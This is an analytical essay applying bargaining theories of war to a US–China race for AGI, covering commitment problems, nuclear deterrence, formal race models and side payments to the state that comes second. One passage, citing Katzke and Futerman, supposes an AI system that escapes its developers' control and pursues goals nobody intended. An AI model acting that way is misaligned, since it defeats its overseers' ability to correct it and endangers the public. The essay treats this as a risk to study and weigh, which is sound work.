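In his model, two states, A and B, divide a territory, and the share each holds in one period determines its chance of winning a war in the next. In each period, A proposes a division, and B accepts it or fights. If the odds change smoothly with territory, the states never go to war, because each time A makes a demand small enough that B does no worse by accepting than by fighting.

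For example, suppose each state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. Let δ be 0.9 again, and let war cost B as much as one period's use of the whole territory is worth. Starting from an even split, A takes 1 percent of the territory in each period, and after 50 periods B has nothing left. B accepts this because its shrinking share is worth about as much in total as going to war, which is four periods' use of the whole territory. If territory had no effect on power, A would take 10 percent at once and then stop.

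Peace can therefore leave B as badly off as losing a war would, though it takes longer. Fearon finds that the outcome depends mainly on how much territory affects the odds of winning a war. If small gains near an even split change the odds a great deal, the state that starts ahead gradually eliminates the other, or nearly does. If they change the odds only a little, concessions continue only until the division is roughly equal.

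War can result when a small concession would sharply raise one side's odds of winning. Fearon imagines two states with their capitals on opposite sides of a river, where a state that gains any land on the far bank is certain to win a war. Suppose A is better at turning its land into military strength and would rather fight than accept the river as a permanent border. B could satisfy A only by giving up some of its own bank. But giving up any land there would make A certain to win a later war, so B fights now. Both would be better off if A could commit to taking a narrow strip and asking for nothing more.

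Besides a jump, the danger requires a dissatisfied state, one that prefers war to living with the present division forever. In Fearon's model, two states that are equally good at turning territory into military strength face this danger only when power is moderately unbalanced. If they are evenly matched, neither is dissatisfied. If one is very weak, war offers it too little, and the other already has nearly everything.

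In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump in the probability of winning can lead to war if the states are patient enough. Powell objects that this result depends on treating the damage from war as a fixed loss while the benefits of winning go on forever, so that the loss matters little to very patient states. If war instead destroys a fraction d of the benefits in every period, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to cause war. When d is 0.2, this is 0.25, such as a rise from 50 to 75 percent. Powell considers jumps of this size less plausible than the small ones that rivers and mountains must often produce. If war destroys more than half of the benefits, the required jump is greater than 1, which is impossible for a change in probability.

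This correction applies only when the state making the concessions also makes the offers, and so keeps the savings from avoiding war. If the dissatisfied state makes the offers, as in the case Fearon studied, a jump of any size can still lead to war between patient states. The destructiveness of war therefore does much more to preserve peace when the weakening state can expect a share of the savings.

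### How indivisibility creates commitment problems

An indivisible stake can cause sudden shifts in power even where power depends smoothly on how much of the stake a state holds. Fearon considers a territory that can change hands only in equal pieces. Giving up one piece abruptly shifts the odds of winning a war, because no smaller concession is possible. However small the pieces are, states that care enough about the future will fight if one of them is dissatisfied.

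According to the reduction, indivisible stakes cause war only because states cannot commit. Fearon's result shows that the inability to commit can also depend on indivisibility to cause war. Neither state in his model can bind itself to anything, yet they stay at peace as long as the territory is divisible and the odds of winning a war change smoothly. When the territory can be transferred only in indivisible pieces, B has to fear what A will do with the strength it gains from a single concession.

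The reduction still holds here, because binding promises would prevent this war too. Commitment is also the more general problem, since every war described in this section involves an inability to commit and only some involve indivisibility. In the worked example, the benefits are perfectly divisible, and B attacks because A is about to become stronger for other reasons. But the reduction is a poor guide to where commitment problems come from.

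The power shift may be divisible, in which case A and B could bargain over how much stronger A becomes. If A agreed to stop when its chance of winning reached 80 percent instead of 95, A could get 5.76 and B 4.24, while war gives each only 4. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* cites research showing that the commitment problem can disappear when the players can bargain over the distribution of power.

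But A can stop at 80 percent only if its power grows by degrees. A government that plans to build 50 warships, for example, can stop at 30. If AGI is a threshold, with little military value below it and a great deal above it, the two states may have no halfway point to agree on. If military power grows with each improvement in AI, they have many possible places to stop.

### Evidence from politics and the laboratory

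Evidence that real conflicts work this way is limited. The strongest statistical support that Powell found comes from politics in American states. When Democrats expected to lose control of the legislature, for example, they were more likely to impose strict procedures on state agencies, which made their policies harder for the next majority to undo. But a few seats can transfer so much power only because strong institutions give control to the majority, and power between armed rivals has other sources.

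In civil wars, the arrival or departure of a foreign backer can change the balance of power quickly. Powell points to a study of 30 civil wars, chosen at random from 139, which found that wars were more likely to end after foreign support for one side changed. Most of these changes did not seem to result from events in the war. This fits the theory, but it is evidence about how wars end, not how they begin.

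Laboratory experiments can control the power shift directly. Tingley used one to test the theory's implication that caring more about the future can make war more likely. This is surprising because players in a prisoner's dilemma usually have more reason to cooperate when they expect to meet again. But a declining state that cares more about the future gives more weight to the years in which it will be weak, so it has more reason to fight now. In the worked example, if δ were 0.7 instead of 0.9, B would not attack even though A's chance was about to rise to 95 percent.

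Tingley recruited 72 students, who played in anonymous pairs. Player A offered player B a share of a resource worth 1 point, or $1. If B refused, each lost 0.2 points and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource for all remaining rounds. A had a 30 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first round and 70 percent in later rounds. After each round, the game had a 30 percent chance of continuing for half of the students and a 70 percent chance for the other half.

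This chance corresponds to δ. When it is 70 percent, a purely self-interested B should refuse every first-round offer, even an offer of the whole resource. When it is 30 percent, A should offer 0.73 and B should accept.

Each student played every other student in the session once, and then played them all again. In the first set of games, students refused first-round offers about equally often whether or not the game was likely to continue. In the second set, they refused 63 percent of these offers when the game was likely to continue and 51 percent when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was much clearer for offers of at least 0.7, with refusal rates of 61 percent and 35 percent. The students seem to have understood the incentives better with practice.

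These results support the direction of the predicted effect but not its size, because the theory predicts that one group will always refuse and the other never will. Some refusals in the group with the shorter games were probably responses to low offers, which averaged 0.63 in the second set of games instead of 0.73. Tingley varied only how long the games were likely to last and kept the power shift the same, so the experiment doesn't show whether people become more likely to fight when the shift exceeds the surplus.

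In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) designed experiments to separate the effects of commitment problems and private information. The commitment problem sharply increased the frequency of conflict. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference. Quek also studied Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War and found them consistent with the experimental results.

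This supports the view that rivals can fight without being mistaken about each other, but it does not show that private information is harmless. When a power shift already leads many pairs of states to fight, private information can't increase conflict as much. It could matter more between states whose relative power is stable.

### AGI as a power shift

Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the theory to AGI. Delaney thinks a state that developed AGI alone would have a more than 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. It might outgrow the rest of the world, build new kinds of weapons or undermine its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. When a state breaks a treaty, other countries can usually punish it by reducing trade or military cooperation. They could do little to a state with a decisive advantage, so whether it kept its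 earlier promises would depend on its goodwill. Its rivals might therefore attack before it gained that advantage.

On this argument, the danger comes from the leading state's inability to promise restraint credibly, not from its AGI itself. If it could guarantee that it would leave other countries alone and share its new wealth, they would much prefer this to risking a nuclear war. In the worked example, any binding division that gives each state more than 4 prevents the war, however strong A is about to become. Delaney suggests that better lie detection, or AI systems that refuse to help subdue other nations, might make such promises credible.

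But the United States and China cannot make binding promises today either, and they are not at war. This inability becomes more dangerous if AGI greatly changes what each could win by fighting. A smaller shift in power would therefore also reduce the danger, even if promises became no more reliable.

Delaney's readers disagreed about the size of the shift. One put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 percent, because reliably disabling a rival's nuclear forces would be very hard. The worked example shows roughly how much this disagreement matters. Suppose B gets nothing after this year if A gains a decisive advantage. If A does not, the odds stay even and B keeps everything that A could not win by fighting. B then attacks if the chance of a decisive advantage is above 44 percent, so it would attack on Delaney's estimate but not on the reader's.

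The answer also depends on how destructive the war would be. If it destroyed half of everything instead of a fifth, B would attack only if the chance of a decisive advantage were above 78 percent. An estimate just above 50 percent would therefore make war attractive only if B expected to limit the damage, for example by sabotaging data centres without provoking a nuclear response.

These calculations also assume that both states know which of them will get AGI first, but in a close race neither does. Suppose the winner will take everything from next year on, and A gives B all of this year's benefits to keep the peace. B then attacks only if its chance of coming first is below one third. So a government that still has a good chance of winning the race has less reason to start a war than one that has clearly fallen behind.

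A government may struggle to tell which position it is in. As Delaney points out, satellites can reveal the size of a rival's data centres but not the algorithms running in them, and developers may keep their best models to themselves for longer. Better information could help the two sides agree on terms, but it could also start a war if a government learned from it that its rival was close to AGI and that little time was left to act.

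Another reader expected AGI to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that grew slowly and attracted little notice at first. If that is right, the closest model is Fearon's series of small concessions. The state that had fallen behind would accept each new demand because no single one was worth a war, and it could end up with almost nothing.

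## Whether the first state to build AGI would take everything

People who call the AGI race winner-take-all have several prizes in mind at once. The first state to build AGI might gain income, military superiority, safety from domination, control over rules that last for generations, and prestige. Some of these prizes would be much easier for two states to share than others.

Money is the simplest stake, because states can divide the income from AGI to the cent, along with much of what produces it, such as computing time or shares in a company. Distrust is the only obstacle to sharing it, since a state would expect nothing from its rival's AGI only if it thought the rival would refuse to pay, or would stop once nobody could make it continue.

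Both states can be fully safe from domination at the same time. The United States and China are now, because each could destroy the other's cities if attacked. Such safety looks scarce only when each government believes it must dominate or be dominated. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that advocates of an American race to AGI argue from this fear of domination rather than from a wish to expand. If so, a reliable guarantee against domination would give them what they want.

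Military superiority is harder to share, because two states cannot both be stronger than each other. They can bargain over how much stronger one will be only if power grows gradually, but the ability to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before they are launched might arrive all at once.

Only some long-run rules could differ from state to state. Constitutions divide authority by territory, subject and veto, and the United States and China could keep writing their own laws at home. A few rules, such as a limit on building still more powerful AI, would work only if they applied everywhere, but two states can write such rules together. Sharing is hardest where a government regards its rival's values as intolerable. Someone who thinks the survival of freedom is at stake may reject any settlement that leaves an authoritarian government with a large say in the future, much as some people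 reject payment for holy land.

The prestige of being first is inherently indivisible, as is prestige among rivals who care only about rank. Governments can reduce this problem by finding more things to be first at. Russia still celebrates the Soviet Union putting the first person in orbit, and the United States still celebrates putting the first person on the Moon.

Military superiority matters most, because a state that could disarm its rival could also take back the income and rewrite the rules. Whether the winner would take everything therefore depends mainly on whether building AGI first would give it a decisive strategic advantage.

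### The case that a small lead would be enough

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first state to build AGI would take everything, and counts it among the three main expert views of where AI is heading. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential version of it in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, who would make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

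Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate what a lead in superintelligence could do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if progress became very fast.

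He also thought this advantage would overcome nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. A dictator who won could keep power permanently, because police and soldiers controlled by AI would never rebel.

The Gulf War supports only part of this. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter the coalition. The coalition also stopped well short of Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein ruled for another twelve years, so a state can win a war overwhelmingly without taking everything the loser has.

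*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of victory. A state with "subnuclear dominance" would prevail in every kind of conflict short of nuclear war, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" would have power that no other state could check. A small lead could grow into either if AI took over AI research, because better AI would then speed up the development of still better AI.

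*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies, not states, but its growth curve shows how this works. The curve runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Along the way, research becomes ten times as fast for the same computing power, and the supply of computing power also grows, so the second half of the progress takes only about 3 months.

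Suppose a rival follows the same path three months behind. The leader has covered about 4 percent of the distance when the rival starts, and the rival is only about halfway when the leader finishes. The rival is still three months behind, but the gap in capability has grown about twelvefold.

Three months later, however, the rival also builds AGI. The leader's advantage is temporary unless it keeps extending its lead or uses that time to hold the rival back, for instance by sabotaging its data centres. The case for winner-take-all therefore depends on the leader being able and willing to act against its rival in time.

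### Why nuclear weapons might survive AGI

Fearon argues against the dominance doctrine in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Until 1945, he argues, a state generally had to defeat its enemy's army before it could do great harm to the enemy's people, so the state with the larger economy and army usually won. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but the United States cannot safely invade it, despite having thousands more warheads.

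Fearon compares the older kind of conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so how much it cares about the outcome matters at least as much as its strength. A government fighting for survival will accept a very high risk, and economic growth from AGI, however large, would not change that.

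To escape the auction, a state with AGI would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons or stop almost all of them from reaching their targets. Destroying them would mean finding and striking submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at nearly the same moment. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work as intended in an operation that nobody could rehearse at full scale. Fearon doubts that even AGI could give a leader a reliable estimate of the odds of success.

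If the attacker must destroy 200 weapons and has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying them all is only 13 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, it would need about a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each one.

A cyberattack on a state's nuclear communications would disable its weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government. The defender can also disconnect its nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks and send orders using random codes printed on paper.

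Fearon draws here on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). To locate every weapon, an attacker must combine data from many kinds of sensor into one reliable picture. Geist uses theoretical computer science to argue that this problem may be intractable for any computer, and that the defender can make it harder by adding decoys. Geist's claim is stronger than Fearon's own, which rests on how many things could go wrong.

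Missile defence has a similar weakness. An attacker can use missiles that change course unpredictably, or surround its warheads with decoys. If no missile could get through, the attacker could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country or release underwater drones near its ports. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AGI that could control the minds of a country's leaders or generals, but he thinks nuclear weapons would be a minor worry in that case. He objects when people invent a new power for AGI each time someone finds a defence against the last one. Some limits should hold for any machine. For example, AGI could not predict a coin toss that a general makes in private. Even a brilliant weapon design would still need factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another.

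He does expect AGI to matter in war. It could help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or seize places that a nuclear power would not risk its cities to defend. Better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. AGI could also weaken existing nuclear forces enough to set off an expensive and dangerous arms race as states rebuilt them.

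Timing is the weakest part of this argument. Many of Fearon's countermeasures, such as hiding weapons in new places, would take a government months or years. If AGI produced new weapons faster than that, the defender could lose its deterrent before it had adapted. But attackers would face delays too, and they would have to overcome forces that already exist, while the defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive an attack.

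Even if Fearon is right, the second state could lose a great deal. Nuclear weapons deter invasion, but they cannot make the leading state share its income, sell its best technology or consult anyone about the rules it sets. The second state would keep its independence but might gain little of the new wealth. It would still be much better off than the party offered nothing in the $100 example. War would also remain ruinous for the leader, so its promise to leave the rival a substantial share would be more credible than if conquest had become easy.

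### Where the two sides part

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reviews the arguments and estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Delaney stresses that the outcome depends on how large the gap between the two countries becomes, not on who arrives first. A state that reached superintelligence a week before its rival would not automatically gain supremacy, and China would probably be safe if its AI always remained nearly as good as America's.

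The two sides therefore disagree largely about speed. If automated research turned a small lead into a very large one within months, the leader might build new weapons before anyone could respond. If progress were slower, the state behind could copy or steal the leader's work, or otherwise catch up. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that a decisive military advantage requires both a sudden leap in capability and a way to defeat nuclear deterrents. With gradual progress, other states would see the danger coming and could keep pace or attack the project.

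Theft could shrink even a large lead. A trained AI model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Partly for this reason, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) considers a decisive lead less likely than advocates of racing believe. Aschenbrenner also warned in 2024 that China could easily steal the key algorithms from American laboratories. But Delaney notes that a state with the same model and far fewer chips might still be unable to compete.

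Delaney is closer to Fearon on nuclear weapons. An attempt to disable an arsenal with miniature drones, for example, would probably miss some of it and could leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let a state get its way, from an overwhelming one, which would let it do so while losing almost nothing. A state with only a decisive advantage might still prefer a deal, because a confrontation would use up resources, interrupt trade and put some of its cities at risk.

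A government that believed its rival was about to gain permanent supremacy might attack even if Fearon were right that no such supremacy was possible. Karl Mueller makes this point in the same volume as Fearon's chapter. He therefore advises a leading state not to exaggerate the military power of AGI when its rival is nervous. He doubts that Washington could do much to prevent such exaggeration, since companies have reason to make large claims to attract investment. Goddard's argument about territory applies here too, because leaders who tell their public that second place means subjugation will find it harder to accept second place on any terms.

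Mistaken beliefs could also keep the peace. China's leaders might expect to copy American advances quickly and put them to better use, or doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. Mueller adds that leaders who go to war rarely take very large risks knowingly. By his argument, a preventive attack is possible without a real decisive advantage, but not necessarily likely.

### What a measured lead can show

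Comparisons between rivals go out of date quickly. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner judged that the best Chinese language models of 2024 were no better than those of second-tier American laboratories. But he warned against counting China out, because Google had seemed far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT and was a serious competitor a year and a half later. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, observes that decisions by private companies now change the competitive balance within weeks or months.

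Publishing research can keep a lead small. In Gan's model, no company could get ahead if all of them published their findings immediately. In practice, companies publish later and keep some of their research private. They would also have good reason to stop publishing if they thought their models had military value.

Computing power is harder to copy than a model. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that an AI chip from China's Huawei was only two to three times worse value for money than its equivalent from America's Nvidia. He was less sure how many such chips China could make. He expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips on the largest projects. China had the advantage in electricity because it had added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total.

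If AI did most AI research, computing power would determine how many artificial researchers each side could run. A state with 16 times its rival's computing power could run about 16 times as many copies of the same model, though its research would probably not go 16 times as fast. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its speed, in which case the better-equipped state's research would go four times as fast. A rival that had stolen the leader's best model could still fall steadily further behind.

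Public comparisons also leave out what companies have not released. In the race model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a company's new capabilities become visible to its rival only after a delay. A longer delay lets the company build a larger lead before the rival responds and makes it more tempting to abandon an agreement to go slowly.

A foreign government that compared only released models could miss such a lead, or fear one that did not exist. Espionage would help, and Delaney doubts that American projects are secure enough to keep China from following their technical progress. But Delaney notes that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than tracking its development.

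Even an accurate measurement of today's lead would be weak evidence about the future, because a three-month lead could mean a small difference in capability now and a very large one once AI does most of the research. The measurement also would not show whether any lead in AI would defeat a nuclear deterrent.

### How race models treat decisiveness

Mathematical models of AI races distinguish how reliably a small lead brings victory from how much better it is to win than to lose, two ideas that the term "winner-take-all" combines.

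Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, represent the first with a number m, which they call decisiveness. Each of two rivals has some capability and gives up part of its performance to make its technology safer. If the resulting performance levels are kA and kB, A's chance of winning is:

e^(m·kA) / (e^(m·kA) + e^(m·kB))

When m is zero, performance makes no difference and each side has an even chance of winning. If A leads by 0.1, on a scale where full safety lowers performance by 1, its chance is 62 percent when m is 5 and 88 percent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, any lead guarantees victory. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), an earlier and widely cited model, assumed this extreme case.

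Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety then does more to improve a state's chances. Decisiveness also changes the effect of rivals knowing how far apart they are. Rivals that learn they are far apart tend to compete less, while rivals that learn they are close cut more corners. The second effect is stronger in very decisive races, so this knowledge makes them more dangerous, but it often makes less decisive races safer.

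The model represents the value of winning with a second number, e, the enmity between the rivals. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − e, so the race is winner-take-all only when e is 1. In the simplest version, where neither side knows how capable it is, each side's safety effort is inversely proportional to e, so halving e doubles the effort until both are as careful as possible. Making losing less bad can therefore make a race safer, even if a small lead still decides who wins.

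*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds something similar when states choose between pausing and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The paper puts the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes all. When the advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, a less severe catastrophe is enough to make a mutual pause stable. States that are almost level are the most likely to race, even if both know how dangerous it is.

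A cheater's chance of winning also depends on how soon its rival would notice the cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares the value of keeping an agreement, set at 1, with what a state could gain by breaking it first. Suppose winning is worth 2, losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, and an uncontrolled race has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Cheating is then worthwhile if it gives the cheater more than a 62.5 percent chance of winning the race that follows. With quick detection that chance might stay near 50 percent and the agreement would hold, but it would fail if the cheater could build a long lead in secret.

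Gan estimates how much of the danger comes from competition for the prize. In the main example, three racing companies have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 4.1 percent if a common rule sets their pace. If the prize no longer depended on who came first, more than 90 percent of that difference would disappear. That share falls to 69 percent when the racing risk is 25 percent. It is smaller in both cases if Gan first makes each company bear the full danger it creates.

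But Gan assumes that racing companies devote half their computing power to research, then sets the strength of the contest at the level that would explain this. The result shows how strong the contest would have to be if companies race that hard. It is not independent evidence that the real prize is winner-take-all, because Gan did not measure how strongly companies respond to the prize.

### A prize that may not be worth winning

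Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that racing would then be self-defeating, because the winner would have to get past three dangers.

The first danger is preventive war by a nuclear-armed rival. The second is loss of control. An AI system that could defeat any army would be just as dangerous to its own country if it pursued goals nobody intended. The leap in capability needed for a decisive advantage would also leave little time to develop methods of control, and a race would draw resources away from that work. The third is a coup, which would be much easier because the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. An American victory might therefore destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

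If the leading state had an 80 percent chance of avoiding each of these dangers, it would have only a 51 percent chance of avoiding all three.

If Katzke and Futerman are right, the two states do not need to divide AGI, because both would prefer that nobody built it. Each would only have to trust the other to hold back. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back should therefore hold back too, since it would get 10 instead of 2.

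With these payoffs, a state should hold back even if it sees only a 12 percent chance that its rival will do the same. But this result depends heavily on the low payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the other would hold back. If it were more than 10, each would do better to race whatever the other did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

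Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, think the situation may well be of that kind. In their model, which also gives the second state a payoff, countries are more likely to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the risks they perceive. Greater perceived risks make cooperation more stable, though countries may still race. So the disagreement is largely about how large the dangers are, and governments will act on their own estimates. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

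Katzke and Futerman give an example of how such a choice could be rational. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, but that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. It would hold back only if it could reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 percent. States that fear each other may therefore race even when the prize is poor.

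Aschenbrenner argued that the leader can make the prize safer by being far ahead. With a two-year lead, the United States could pause for months to solve safety problems, whereas a two-month lead would leave no margin. He thought a treaty would be too unstable an alternative because either side could break out of it too easily. Emery-Xu and colleagues give him some support, finding that rivals compete less when they know they are far apart. But Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival is least likely to attack when it still thinks it can win, so a lead large enough to allow caution could also provoke a war.

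Katzke and Futerman's argument has less force against a government that wants AGI for faster growth and better conventional weapons. The argument assumes that the first state to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage, which Fearon rejects. A government that agreed with him could still want those benefits, and would have less reason to fear provoking an attack or coming second. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, but its rival would have to be able to tell the difference.

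## Paying the state that comes second

Side payments restored the bargaining range in the $100 example because one party could take the whole object and pay the other for it. In an AI race, a similar deal would have one state build AGI first and the other accept coming second in return for something it valued more than its chances in a fight.

The $100 example assumes that the party with the object has enough money to pay and that the other party can keep what it receives, but neither is certain in an AI race.

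### What a leader could pay with

Money is the simplest payment. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States could offer other countries, also suggests power grids, medical technology and access to profitable investment funds. The leader could promise a percentage of AI profits instead of a fixed sum. This would help when nobody knows what AGI will be worth, because the payment would rise or fall with the profits.

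Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort the ways of sharing AI's benefits into sharing resources, access to AI, and profits. Resources could include computing power, which the United States has plenty of. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were there in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

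A rival could also own part of the company that builds AGI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that AGI companies encourage people all over the world to buy their shares. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* explains that foreign governments could buy them too. A Chinese state fund that owned a tenth of an American AGI company would profit if the company succeeded and lose money if anyone sabotaged it. Permission to buy shares at the market price could be valuable if the market underestimated AGI, though the shares themselves would not be a gift.

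Finally, the leading state could give way in another dispute. Beijing might care more about American export controls or arms sales to Taiwan than about any sum of money it was likely to be offered.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes between sharing benefits, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, and sharing power, which makes the recipient stronger relative to the giver. The two overlap, since enough money also buys power. According to the essay, benefits alone are unlikely to persuade China to stop developing its most advanced AI, because the United States could later break the agreement and leave China with little in return.

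### Before and after the power shift

If the leader pays before it has AGI, the recipient does not have to trust it to pay later. But the leader can pay only with what it already has or can borrow. In the earlier worked example, the most A could credibly offer was worth 3.16 to B, which expected 4 from fighting. An extra payment of 0.84, or about ten months' benefits, would close the gap. If A borrowed that amount, it would still have 6 after repaying the loan, compared with 4 from a war.

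A foreign lender would face the same problem as B, because it would have to trust a much more powerful A to repay. A's own citizens might be more willing to lend, if they expected their courts and legislature to keep protecting them.

Payments made after AGI could be much larger than payments made now. The Carnegie Endowment reports that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2 percent of US GDP. If the United States paid China that amount now and AGI then made the American economy ten times as large, a yearly payment of 5 percent of US income would be 25 times the size of the first payment.

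A promise that large could attract even a government that distrusted it. If China saw only a 10 percent chance that the United States would pay, the expected payment each year would still be two and a half times the sum paid now. But this calculation treats every extra dollar as equally valuable, and it leaves out what else an unrestrained United States might do to China.

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, like Delaney, warns that a state with a decisive advantage could break its promises with few consequences. Governments that believed, even mistakenly, that a rival was about to gain such an advantage might refuse deals they would otherwise want.

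Paying early is risky for the leader too, because the recipient might take the money and keep racing. The leader could pay in instalments and stop if it caught the recipient cheating. But the later instalments would come due when the leader was close to AGI and needed the recipient's cooperation less. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that China could halt its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. That threat would weaken as the American lead grew.

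Shares in an AGI company fall between the two kinds of payment. The recipient gets the shares in advance, but most of the income comes later, and the leader's government could seize them. Bostrom's proposal relies on existing property rights and includes measures to reduce the risk of seizure. The risk of scaring off other foreign investors would deter the government from seizing one investor's shares for as long as it needed their money. Access to an AI model over the internet is less secure than shares, since the provider can cut it off at any time. The leader could also place money in escrow, but the escrow holder would have to resist pressure from a state with AGI.

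### A second prize in a race

Whether a prize for the loser slows a race depends on where the money comes from and what the loser must do to get it. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, model teams that invest in research to win a prize worth 1. If a team invests x and its rival invests y, the team's chance of building AGI is:

a × x / (b + x + y)

Here a is the best chance the team's technology allows, and b measures how hard the research is. Each team tries to maximise its chance of winning without expecting to lose money. If each unit of investment costs c, the strongest team invests a/c − b and weaker teams stay out.

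Naudé and Dimitri then add a smaller prize for advanced AI that falls short of AGI. This makes research less risky, so teams invest more. For example, if a and c are both 0.5 and b is 0.2, the strongest team invests 0.8 and has a 40 percent chance of building AGI. With a second prize worth 0.4, which the team would have at best a 50 percent chance of winning, it invests 1.2 and its chance of building AGI rises to 43 percent.

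Naudé and Dimitri still recommend such prizes, because they expect better-funded research to produce better AI. But their model has no separate measure of safety, and they acknowledge that a greater chance of AGI makes public control more urgent.

Unlike a side payment, this prize comes on top of the winner's prize, and a team can get it only by doing the research. A payment out of the winner's prize is more like a tax, which has the opposite effect in the model. With the same numbers and no second prize, a 20 percent tax on the winner reduces investment from 0.8 to 0.6.

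### How large a share stops the rush

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, models a transfer from the winner to the loser directly. Two equally capable states decide when to deploy AGI worth V. Deployment costs I, and the AGI is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is safe, the state that deploys first gets a share 1 − S of its value and the other gets S. If it is unsafe, each suffers damage D. The expected payoffs are therefore:

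- for the first state, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other state, SπV − (1 − π)D

Each state wants to go first if the first payoff is larger. The expected damage is the same in both, so it cancels out, and a state rushes to deploy once V is greater than:

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose I is 10, D is 200 and the AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If the loser gets nothing, the states rush to deploy once AGI is worth 12.5. But the first state expects to gain from deploying only once AGI is worth 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, because a state in it deploys AGI at an expected loss to avoid losing to its rival.

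A modest share for the loser does not solve the problem. If the loser's share, S, is 25 percent, the states wait until AGI is worth 25, but the winner keeps less of the value and breaks even only when AGI is worth about 83. The suicide region disappears when S reaches about 44 percent. The states then wait until AGI is worth 112.5, the value at which their combined payoff turns positive. The required share approaches half as the possible damage grows.

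With an equal split, neither state gains from going first, however valuable AGI becomes. But each would then prefer the other to pay the cost of deployment, so they would also need to share that cost.

Tan assumes that the winner hands over the loser's share. If both states expect it to do so only half the time, a promised 44 percent has the same effect as a reliable 22 percent. The value at which they rush to deploy then falls from 112.5 to 22.5, so distrust undoes most of the promise's benefit in this example.

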